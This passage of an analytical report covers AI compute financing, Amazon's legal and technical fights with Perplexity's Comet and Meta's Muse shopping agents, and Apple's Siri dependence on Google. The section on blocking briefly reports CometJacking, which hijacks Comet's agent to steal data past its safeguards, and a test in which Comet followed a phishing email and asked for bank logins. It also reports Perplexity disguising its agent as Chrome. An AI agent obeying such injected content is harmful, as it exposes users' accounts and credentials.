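Owning both a platform and an AI developer has not yet put SpaceX ahead in AI. All 11 of Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by the time of the Cursor deal, and Musk said that xAI "was not built right" the first time. SpaceX has also rented computers to its competitors. Google agreed in June to pay it $920 million a month, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic,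 Adding It Up*. A company with a weaker model may earn more by renting computers to the leading developers than by competing with them, and Amazon is in the same position.

### Circular money and fewer independent rivals

Critics call many of these deals circular because part of the money returns to the company that paid it. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it all on renting that company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and owns $10 billion of shares before any outside customer has paid anything. This is ordinary financing if customers arrive, but if they don't, the cloud company loses the revenue and the value of its shares at the same time.

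Anthropic's revenue from customers was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, well above its computing bill of about $19 billion, so it was not simply returning investors' money to them through computing purchases. The risk lies in the commitments for later years, which were made on the assumption that revenue will keep growing. OpenAI had announced more than $1 trillion of infrastructure obligations by late 2025, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025).

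Suppliers have also started to guarantee their customers' debts. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom would pay at most about $43 billion. Anthropic can also pay part of its rent by giving Broadcom notes that can convert into shares. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, says such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

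Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, is less worried. She argues in Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) that AI companies have more capital and clearer ways of making money than the internet companies that crashed around 2000, but warns that nobody knows how long the equipment will stay useful.

These ties can weaken competition even without a crash. Cloud companies decide who gets scarce computers, and they also sell models that compete with their customers' models. Anthropic warned in its filing that they can see its prices and commercial terms and might favor their own models. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that this has happened. An investor in two competitors also gains little when one wins customers from the other by cutting prices. Microsoft has invested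 in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, planned to put $50 billion into OpenAI. Cursor, which had been one of the largest independent buyers of models, now belongs to a company that makes them.

The best reply to these worries is that developers no longer depend on any one cloud. Anthropic buys from the three largest providers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as from SpaceX and smaller companies such as Nscale and Lambda. The three largest account for less than a third of its $895 billion. OpenAI rents from Google, has a $300 billion agreement with the software company Oracle and has planned to use Amazon's chips, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes. Both developers can therefore make suppliers compete for their business before they sign.

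Developers have less freedom after signing. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036, so adding another supplier mostly adds to its costs. Using several clouds keeps a developer from depending on a single provider, but the developer still depends on a few companies, most of which also invest in it or compete with it.

### Who could leave if AI improved sharply

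Suppose one developer's models improved so much within a year that customers no longer regarded other models as substitutes. If that developer were OpenAI, it could not take its models away from Microsoft before 2033. Microsoft could keep the best released model in Office even if OpenAI preferred to sell it only through ChatGPT. This protects Microsoft against displacement, and Apple and Meta have no publicly known protection as strong. Microsoft could also walk away from OpenAI, but that would cost it much of its AI revenue. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes about 70 percent of that revenue to OpenAI.

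Anthropic could not stop renting computing power from its cloud providers, and in a boom it would not want to. It told investors that access to computing power would be the main limit on advanced AI, and it would already have contracts for a great deal of it. A small-scale shortage occurred in the summer of 2026, when demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked and its expensive short-term contracts came to $5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. If its models were far ahead, Anthropic might instead stop selling them through the clouds, where its contracts allow that. Many of those customers would probably then buy from Anthropic directly, and the clouds would lose their sales fees but still be paid for computing power.

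Amazon and Google would gain as cloud providers and shareholders, but their stakes are a poor hedge against losing their own businesses. Amazon owns 9 percent of Anthropic, so Anthropic would have to gain about $11 in value to offset each dollar lost by Amazon's retail business. Microsoft owns 24 percent of OpenAI, which would have to gain about $4 for each dollar Microsoft lost. Gains that large could happen if AI improved sharply and created new wealth, but not if slower progress mainly shifted customers from one company to another.

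SpaceX could leave most easily, because its agreement with Anthropic can end at 90 days' notice. Musk has also told staff that the company "must succeed on the software front". If a breakthrough made computers far more valuable for training its own models, SpaceX would have good reason to take back the ones Anthropic uses, and Anthropic would have to replace them when they were hardest to find.

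## Whether platforms can keep outside AI agents out

A contract can keep an AI developer from leaving a platform, but it doesn't restrict agents whose developers never signed one. Meta had no agreement with Amazon when its agent, Muse, began shopping in Amazon's store in September 2026. If a store can block such agents, it can also charge for access, and people who expect the owners of distribution to win are relying on that. If it can't block them, whoever runs the agent can use the store without paying for access. Amazon has tested whether platforms can keep agents out further than any other platform firm, first in court against the start-up Perplexity and then in a standoff with Meta.

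### What Amazon stands to lose

Merchants bid for places in Amazon's search results. A shoe brand might bid for the words "running shoes", and if it wins, its shoes appear near the top with a "Sponsored" label. The brand pays only when someone clicks. If it pays $1 a click and one in ten visitors buys the $100 shoes, each sale costs the brand $10 in advertising, which Amazon earns on top of its $15 commission.

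An agent can read the whole page of results and open only the pair it has chosen. Brands would stop paying for placements that made no difference, so Amazon would keep the $15 and lose most of the $10. The loss might be smaller if agents keep favoring products near the top of a list, as they did in the tests behind Affonso's simulation.

Amazon takes in $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly 10 percent of its revenue, Herrera reports. Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026) puts the most recent twelve months at $78 billion. Advertising matters even more to Amazon's profit. Outside its cloud business, Amazon's operating income, including from advertising, was about $10.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while advertising revenue is between $17 billion and $20 billion a quarter. Selling advertising costs much less than running warehouses,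 so Amazon's retail business might well lose money without it.

### The suit against Perplexity

Perplexity runs an AI search engine and a web browser called Comet. Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant, can find and order products through a user's Amazon account. Amazon says Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by its agents, then resumed it by disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

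Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Its complaint compared Perplexity to a trespasser who uses "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity also said Amazon sued because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising.

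Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. A company can sue under it if someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, obtains information that way and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction barring Comet's agent from customers' Amazon accounts until the case is decided. The judge followed an older case in which Power Ventures kept using Facebook with users' consent after Facebook had told it to stay away. The court in that case required permission from both the users and Facebook.

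The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction while it considered Perplexity's appeal, and threw the injunction out on August 4. Three judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking law because the person using Comet, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Legal commentator Kieran McCarthy, who had called the lower court's reasoning "shockingly poor", took the ruling as agreement with that criticism in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

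Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, August 19, 2026). The court refused on September 10. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that evidence from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

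Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss the new complaint. At the November 20 hearing, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had narrowed the suit but let Amazon go ahead with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet made a final ruling on who is right.

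### Why Comet's design decided the appeal

The appeals judges looked closely at which computer talks to which. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon:

1. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
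3. The servers send back directions, such as where to click next.
4. The browser follows them on Amazon's site.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as a person, so they treated the Assistant as the user's tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for using an agent. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that, in deciding whether Amazon needed an injunction, the judges found its evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

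The judges left open that a developer might count as the one accessing the shop if its own servers contacted the shop directly, or if it controlled the agent more closely. Many newer agents work this way. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent browses on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides, and Muse also runs in a virtual machine. If Muse's machine is in Meta's data centers, the ruling protects Meta much less than it protects Perplexity.

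This also helps explain Amazon's new approach. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, the reason for the August ruling no longer applies, at least for the products where that happened. The surviving claims about iPhones and iPads could matter for the same reason if the assistant works differently on those devices than on a desktop computer.

A rule that depends on where the agent's software runs seems unlikely to last, since a user who asks for wide-fitting running shoes doesn't know or care where it runs. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) proposes a test based on whom the agent is acting for. A developer whose agent does what the user asked would share the user's permission to enter the site. The developer would lose that permission if it used the visit for its own purposes, for instance by collecting Amazon's prices to use in its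 own product while the user shopped. The test's weakness is that the shop can't see what the user asked for, so it would often have to sue to find out.

### What Amazon can still do

The ruling left open claims in contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves. Its customers have agreed to those conditions, so they are most clearly in breach, but Amazon has little wish to sue them. To win a contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted the conditions. That may be why the conduct of Perplexity's employees came up, since an employee who tries out an agent on Amazon is also using Amazon.

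The most relevant tort is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's movable property, such as a server. eBay won a court order on this ground in 2000 against a company whose crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, accounted for about 1.5 percent of eBay's daily traffic. Intel lost a similar case in 2003 because a former employee's mass emails had not damaged its computers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases. An agent that buys one pair of shoes puts hardly any load on a server, so Amazon would probably have to rely on the combined traffic of many agents.

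Amazon could also close the accounts of customers who use outside agents. Wu notes that Amazon's terms allow this and that there is no sign in the court record that it has done so to anyone who used the Assistant. Closing accounts would drive away paying customers.

Amazon can still block agents by technical means without a court's permission, because the Ninth Circuit only stopped it from using hacking law against Perplexity. In November 2025, Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* reported that Amazon had added rules against two more OpenAI programs, including the one that fetches live web pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question. OpenAI's economists estimate that such programs help answer about 50 million shopping questions a day.

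These barriers work best against visitors that comply with them. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which websites look for signs of automation, such as an unusual browser signature or a very fast stream of requests, and developers learn to hide them. An agent that works through a normal browser in which the user has already logged in is hard to tell from a person. Perplexity had an incentive to hide its agent, but Meta would find that harder because it is a public company, its agent has more than 10 million users, and it rents computing power from Amazon.

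### Muse and the block

Meta launched its AI assistant Muse on September 8, 2026, and a week later it was the top free app in Apple's US App Store, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, but Meta declined. On the evening of September 20, people who sent Muse to Amazon began to see a notice about "an unauthorized AI agent", as Bishop (2026) first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

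Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details and scrapes data from their accounts. Constantin reports another complaint, that Muse bypasses the personalized parts of Amazon's pages and so shows people products that don't fit their history. Meta says that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them, asks the user before taking sensitive actions, and has a second agent, Sentinel, that must approve anything Muse sends online.

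Amazon also defended the block on the grounds that services normally get a business's agreement before acting as its intermediary. Delivery apps ask restaurants before taking orders for them, and travel sites make agreements with airlines. An Amazon spokesperson said such opt-in rules were standard practice, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Amazon doesn't follow the same rule itself. Its Buy for Me feature orders goods from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Amazon says the feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which means a small shop that has never heard of it is included unless it objects. Meta is also inconsistent, since the terms of WhatsApp, which it owns, restrict automated access.

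Sales through outside agents were still small. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that shopping was Muse's most common use, that more than a quarter of its roughly 10 million users shopped with it, and that the average purchase was above $200 (Herrera 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). If 2.5 million people each made one $200 purchase, the total would be $500 million, less than a tenth of one percent of Amazon's yearly revenue. Andy Jassy told investors that few customers bought through outside agents because the experience was "still not great". A 2025 Morgan Stanley report forecast that AI agents would handle $190 billion to $385 billion of American online shopping by 2030, several hundred times that $500 million.

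In November Jassy said that Amazon had not ruled out admitting outside agents if they offered a "fair exchange of value". Later that month Herrera reported that Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss a deal. The two main issues were what search results Muse would show and what would happen to advertising. Amazon's executives also feared that agents would weaken its relationship with customers. Both chief executives would probably have to approve any agreement, and the companies had not reached one by November 25.

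### Why Walmart and Shopify let Muse in

Walmart and Best Buy agreed to work with Muse, as did Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other merchants. Shopify has also built storefronts where AI agents can find products and pay. These companies probably had more to gain than Amazon and less to lose.

Suppose a shop earns c from an order and a from advertising along the way. If a person shops there, it earns c + a, but if an agent does, it earns only c. When the shop blocks agents, a share s of the people who would have sent one come and shop in person, and the others buy elsewhere. Blocking therefore pays if s(c + a) is greater than c, or

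s > c / (c + a)

With the $15 commission and $10 of advertising from the example above, Amazon gains from blocking agents if more than 60 percent of those shoppers come back.

| Per $100 order | Amazon | A shop with little advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Earned on the order itself | $15 | $15 |
| Earned from advertising | $10 | $2 |
| Total if a person shops | $25 | $17 |
| Total if an agent shops | $15 | $15 |
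| Share of shoppers who must come back for blocking to pay | 60% | 88% |

Shoppers whose agents are blocked are also more likely to come back to Amazon than to other retailers. Many Amazon customers pay for Prime and expect to find almost anything there, while someone whose agent can't get into Best Buy may buy the television from another shop. Walmart has another reason to welcome Muse, because some of the shoppers Amazon turns away will buy from Walmart instead. The choice is even easier for Shopify, because it earns more when its merchants sell more and has no large marketplace of its own to protect.

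The calculation leaves out what happens over time. Letting Muse in would help Meta build the habit of shopping through agents, which threatens Amazon, so Amazon might block it even if doing so lost a little money on today's orders. But the share of blocked shoppers who come back to Amazon should fall as agents improve. Someone who uses an agent once a month for a large purchase will still open the Amazon app for everything else, but someone whose agent buys all the household's supplies may not notice that Amazon is missing. If AI did most of the shopping, a shop that blocked agents would turn away most of its customers.

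### Amazon's figures for its own assistant

Amazon wants its customers to use its own agent, Alexa for Shopping. Jassy said in October that more than 400 million customers had used it in the past year and that "customer interactions" had grown 570 percent. He also said American customers who use it spend 50 percent more per order than those who don't.

The 400 million figure is a poor measure of how many people chose the assistant. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Amazon began showing the assistant's answers by default in the search bar. The assistant's predecessor, Rufus, appeared only when a shopper clicked an icon. A person who typed "running shoes" and got a comparison from Alexa may therefore count as a user. The change could also account for much of the growth in interactions.

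The spending figure doesn't show that the assistant makes people spend more, because people ask for advice more often about expensive products, such as vacuum cleaners, than about cheap ones, such as toothpaste. Suppose a routine order costs $30 and an order that needs some thought costs $90. If half of the orders made with the assistant need thought, they average $60. If only one in six of the other orders does, those average $40. The assistant's users then spend 50 percent more per order, even though the assistant hasn't changed any purchases. Muse's average of more than $200 may have a similar explanation, and may also be high because people who try a new agent in its first weeks tend to be well off.

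Amazon could test whether the assistant raises spending by offering it to a random half of its customers and comparing what each half spent over several months. If spending did rise, the assistant would replace some of Amazon's lost advertising revenue, and Amazon would have a strong reason to keep Muse out. Shoppers might be less pleased, because an assistant can raise spending by steering them toward more expensive products as well as by helping them find what they need.

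### The case for blocking

Besides protecting its advertising, Amazon has legitimate security reasons to keep agents out. An agent that can log in to an account can do damage if someone tricks it. PPC Land reports that Amazon's complaint against Perplexity cited CometJacking, an attack that takes over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser and makes it steal data. The attack got past Comet's safeguards with a simple encoding of the data. Amazon also cited tests in which Comet followed a phishing email to a scam website and asked its user for bank login details.

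Privacy is a related concern. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet's terms let Perplexity collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. An Amazon customer whose data leaked through Comet would probably blame Amazon as well as Perplexity. A proposed class action of November 2026 alleges that Comet kept sending the full addresses of the pages people visited after they had switched that off, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. The court has not ruled on this.

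An agent can also make mistakes. If it orders shoes in the wrong size, Amazon has to take them back and may get the complaint, although it had no part in the choice. Amazon also wrote in its letter that Comet didn't offer customers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way to them, which saves packaging and trips.

These reasons support some control over agents, but not blocking all of them. Amazon could ask agents to identify themselves, limit what they can open and require the user to confirm each purchase. It hasn't found a version of Muse it is willing to admit on those terms, and its talks with Meta have been mainly about search results and advertising, which suggests that money matters at least as much as security. Amazon demands that agents identify themselves, but as long as a shop blocks every agent that does, honest agents do worse than disguised ones.

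### The case for a right to delegate

Pattison and colleagues argue that someone who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent to use it for them. Shops already allow this with people, such as an assistant who logs in and orders office supplies for an employer. An agent that acts for one user, within that user's rights, also has little in common with the bots that existing rules target, which mostly copy prices and content for companies unknown to the user.

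They add two conditions to deal with the problem of honest agents. Agents should disclose who they are acting for and why, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents. A platform could then restrict an agent only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means that works. Under these rules, Amazon could require Muse to identify itself and could slow it down if it sent too many requests, but couldn't refuse it just for being an agent.

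The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University welcomed the August ruling as a win for users and for the journalists and researchers who study platforms, because their research also relies on tools that automate access to people's own accounts.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model three ways to decide whether an agent can access a platform and ask which would give everyone the best reason to invest. They define a delegation right narrowly, as one that the user can withdraw at any time and that lets the agent act under the user's identity, doing only what the user could do by hand.

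Suppose a developer can create $16 million of value by spending $10 million to make its agent work well on a shopping site. If the site can block the agent at will, it can wait until the developer has spent the money and then demand half of the value. That would leave the developer with $8 million, less than it spent, so a developer that expects this demand won't invest. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

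Now suppose users have an unconditional right to send agents. The site can no longer threaten the developer, so the developer keeps $12 million and builds the agent. But the agent causes $3 million of fraud, and the developer bears only $500,000 of that. A $1 million safety check would prevent the fraud, but the developer skips it because it would save the developer only $500,000.

Zhang and Xu favor certified delegation, in which an agent gets protected access only if it meets a standard for security, accountability and data handling. The developer pays for the check, still makes $1 million, and prevents the fraud.

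| Who decides whether the agent gets in | What the developer does | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Doesn't build the agent | $0 |
| The user | Builds it without the safety check | $3 million |
| A certification standard | Builds it with the safety check | $5 million |

Certification isn't the best approach under all assumptions. Zhang and Xu find that the case for platform control is stronger where agents can do a lot of harm to other people, as on a social network, where one user's agent can read many friends' messages. Their simulations illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its effects in any real dispute. The result also depends on who writes the standard. Amazon could write one that Muse would find hard to pass, and AI developers might leave out the safety check.

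Neither paper resolves the main disagreement, which is whether lost advertising counts as a harm that a platform may protect itself against. If it does, Amazon's block is easy to justify. Otherwise, Amazon would have to let agents in and earn the money another way, perhaps through higher commissions, which merchants would partly pass on to shoppers who don't use agents. A platform can reasonably say that it built its shop expecting advertising income, but broadcasters also built their business on advertising, and viewers still don't have to watch the commercials.

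American law gives outside AI agents no general right to access platforms, while the European Union requires some large platforms to give other companies access. Where no such duty applies, platforms and agent companies bargain over access, and the terms depend on how much each side needs the other.

### What a settlement would decide

In 2023, Amazon and Meta made an earlier shopping deal to let people buy Amazon products without leaving Facebook or Instagram. Meta earns money from the advertisements and Amazon from the purchases, according to Tyagi's *Amazon, Meta Reportedly Discuss Restoring Muse Shopping Bot Access*. Both gained because people saw advertisements in Meta's apps and then bought from Amazon, but someone shopping through Muse might not see any advertisements.

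Who decides which products Muse sees may matter more than the size of Meta's fee on purchases, which UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store* describes as small. If Amazon ranks the products and keeps its sponsored listings, merchants still have to pay Amazon for attention. If Muse ranks them, merchants will try to win Meta's favor instead, and Amazon becomes one of several companies that can store and deliver the shoes. The table applies this to the $25 that Amazon earns when a person buys the $100 pair.

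| Term of the deal | Owners of distribution keep the gains | The agent's owner displaces the shop | The two sides integrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ranks the products | Amazon, with sponsored places | Muse, without them | Amazon, to a standard both accept |
| Who keeps the order history | Amazon | Meta | Both |
| How easily Amazon can end access | At short notice | Hardly at all, because shoppers would go elsewhere | Only when a long contract ends |
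| Meta's income per order | $2 | $5 | $5, half of the advertising |
| Amazon's income per order | $23 | $10 | $20 |

The amounts are invented, but they show why Amazon might agree to pay Meta $5 in one deal and refuse in another. Under integration, Amazon would pay the $5 out of advertising income that the deal preserved, whereas under displacement it would have lost that income and would have to pay out of the commission.

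Amazon shut out OpenAI's crawlers but later became its partner, which points toward integration. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* expected OpenAI's models to improve Amazon's shopping assistant, and Amazon's stock and delivery data to fill a gap in ChatGPT's checkout. If Meta gets a similar agreement, the block will have served Amazon as a bargaining position. Perplexity is smaller and has less to offer in return, which is one reason it ended up in court.

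A win for Muse would show that the company whose agent people use can take customers from the company that owns the shop. It would not be a clear win for AI developers over platforms, because Meta is also a platform firm. OpenAI, which launched its own agents, called Dots, in September, would benefit from the same precedent without owning a social network. A more basic uncertainty is whether shoppers want agents to buy for them at all (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon's fight with Meta*). If most people keep using AI to compare products and then order the goods themselves, Amazon can block outside agents for years and lose little.

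## Whether platforms can change their AI supplier at will

A platform that keeps other companies' agents out still needs a good AI model for its own assistant. Apple relies more heavily on one outside supplier than Microsoft or Amazon does. That supplier is Google, whose Android software runs most of the phones that compete with the iPhone. Apple's bargaining position depends on whether it could replace Google, and how good its second choice would be.

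### The Siri upgrade that Apple couldn't finish

In 2024 Apple promised a much more capable Siri as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the features advertised for the iPhone 16 were missing at launch and that some customers filed a class action. In June 2025 Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, blamed the first design of the new system, which had not reached the quality customers expected, Observer reports. John Giannandrea stepped down as head of AI, and much of the work passed to Amar Subramanya, who had worked on Gemini at Google.

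Siri could already hand difficult questions to ChatGPT during this time, under a partnership that Apple and OpenAI announced in 2024. So Apple had access to a strong outside model and still had a weak assistant. Passing a question to a chatbot is easy, but finding the right email, understanding what is on the screen and then acting in another app requires software that connects the model to the phone. Changing suppliers would not have provided that software.

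### What is public about the agreement with Google

Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" in a joint statement on January 12, 2026, saying that the next generation of Apple's own models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). They did not disclose the price or the length of the contract. A person familiar with the deal told Axios that it was not exclusive (*Apple picks Google to make Siri smarter*), which matters because a US court had limited Google's exclusive contracts.

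The price usually quoted for Apple's deal with Google is $1 billion a year. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) explains that this figure comes from reporting in late 2025, before the deal was public, that Apple was planning to pay about that much. Later articles often repeat it as fact. Another common figure, $5 billion, is an estimate by Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management. The two figures would agree if $5 billion were the total for a five-year contract, but neither company has confirmed any of this.

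A fee of $1 billion would be about 2 percent of what Apple spends on research and development. Google pays Apple billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on the iPhone because it earns advertising income from the people who use it. Siri sends Google neither searches nor users, so these payments do not show that Google needs Apple more than Apple needs Google.

Apple's rights over the technology may matter more than the fee. Gruber (2026) quotes a report by The Information that Apple has complete access to the Gemini model in its own data centers and can use it to make smaller models. The method is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the answers of a large one. A company that has distilled a model may keep the smaller models when the contract ends, while one that only buys answers loses access. Whether Apple could keep using its smaller models is not public.

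### How a request travels through Siri AI

Suppose the runner asks Siri which shoes a friend recommended. Apple's executives described the route such a request takes in a talk that 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* transcribes:

1. Software on the phone, the System Orchestrator, works out what the request needs.
2. It searches an index of the user's messages, emails and files, which stays on the phone, and can also read what is on the screen.
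3. If the request is simple, a model on the phone writes the answer.
4. If it is harder, the phone sends it to a larger model on the privacy-protected servers of Private Cloud Compute.
5. For current events, Siri looks things up in Apple's own knowledge service and not in Google Search.
6. If the user wants something done, such as adding a reminder, the orchestrator uses a set of actions that apps make available.

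Apple has five models for this work. A model's parameters are the numbers set during training, and having more of them usually makes a model more capable and increases the memory it needs.

| Model | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Everyday language tasks, with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer, more powerful devices | Dictation and expressive voices; uses 1 to 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time |
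| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's chips, in Private Cloud Compute | Most requests that leave the device |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's chips, in Private Cloud Compute | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud, under Private Cloud Compute's rules | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

According to Expansión's *No es Gemini* (2026), Apple told reporters in October that the device handles about 60 percent of requests and that AFM 3 Cloud handles the great majority of the rest. If "great majority" means nine in ten, only about 4 percent of requests reach Google's data centers. But a kitchen timer and a complicated travel plan each count as one request, and the few requests that go to Google may be the ones that would make someone choose one phone over another.

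### What Apple could take elsewhere

Apple controls the parts that handle personal data and nearly everything the user sees. It also has some control inside Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that an iPhone will send data only to software that Apple has approved with a cryptographic signature. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware involved. For the most sensitive components, it checks the software through two independent suppliers, so that compromising one company would not be enough to expose users' data. If these protections work as Apple describes, Google can't read the data that passes through its machines.

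Apple has not published enough to show how much of the models is its own work. Federighi said that Apple uses none of Google's assistant, and Apple's staff told Expansión that the new Siri "is not Gemini", but these statements are about Google's finished products. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Subramanya as saying that Apple refined its four smaller models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Apple also did the early training on Google-designed chips. Jason Cross of Macworld, whose analysis 9to5Mac summarizes, concludes that the four smaller models are custom versions of Gemini and that the fifth, Cloud Pro, is essentially Google's standard model with different training data.

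If the agreement ended, the models on people's phones and on Apple's own servers would keep working unless the contract forbids it. Apple would have to host Cloud Pro elsewhere. Other cloud companies offer Nvidia's chips, but the security system partly depends on Titan, a Google chip, so Apple would have to redo some of the security work. The main difficulty would be building the next generation of models, because Apple would need either another developer's model to learn from or a much better one of its own.

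The Google deal is a guide to how long changing suppliers would take. Apple signed in January, showed the new Siri in June and released a test version in English in September. Eight months is fast for a system on this scale, and Apple would not have to repeat all of the work to switch again. Still, it is a long time to leave customers with an outdated assistant when competitors release new models every few months.

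### Hidden code that lets another model answer

In September 2026 a developer known as pdfu found two unannounced mechanisms in Apple's new operating systems. One, Model Delegation, let Anthropic's Claude appear in Siri's menu next to ChatGPT. Laurence's *Et si iOS 27 permettait de remplacer Siri AI par Claude* describes a demonstration in which the user asked for a reminder through Claude. Claude interpreted the request and Siri created the reminder. Claude also made a spreadsheet file, which Siri could not do alone.

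Using the second mechanism, the developer replaced Siri's own server model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which received the instructions and list of tools that Apple's model normally gets. GPT-5.6 could take actions on the device and use personal data, and its answer came back in Siri's voice, according to Pplware's *iOS 27 esconde um segredo*. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) called the support for outside models surprisingly deep.

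Neither mechanism is available to customers. Apple has not opened Model Delegation to developers, and no setting lets anyone replace Siri's model. The Next Web's *Apple’s real AI story isn’t Siri* reports that Apple has announced a more limited layer that lets app makers swap in outside models such as Claude within their own apps.

| Way in | What the outside model does | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
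| ChatGPT extension | Answers questions that the user sends to it | Available; off by default |
| Layer for app developers | Runs inside a developer's own app | Announced |
| Model Delegation | Appears in Siri's menu; Siri carries out the action | Code only |
| Replacement of the server model | Plans the whole request behind Siri's voice | Code only |

The finding is good evidence that Apple built Siri so that its model can be replaced, but weaker evidence that Apple could replace Google's model without anyone noticing. A demonstration shows that another model can understand the instructions, but not that it answers as well, as quickly or as cheaply for hundreds of millions of people. Apple had another reason to write such code, since European regulators want rival assistants to have the same access to the phone as Siri.

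Privacy would be a bigger obstacle than the code. When GPT-5.6 runs on OpenAI's own servers, Apple can no longer promise that nobody else handles the data. For Apple to keep that promise, a new supplier would have to let its model run on machines that Apple's software controls, and a developer that guards its models closely might refuse. Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at Cambridge, suggested to Kahn and Nolan that Google may have won the contract partly because it owns its cloud and could offer guarantees that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't match. Open-weight models avoid the problem, since Apple could run one on its own servers without the developer's cooperation.

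### ChatGPT's place in Siri, and the lawsuit

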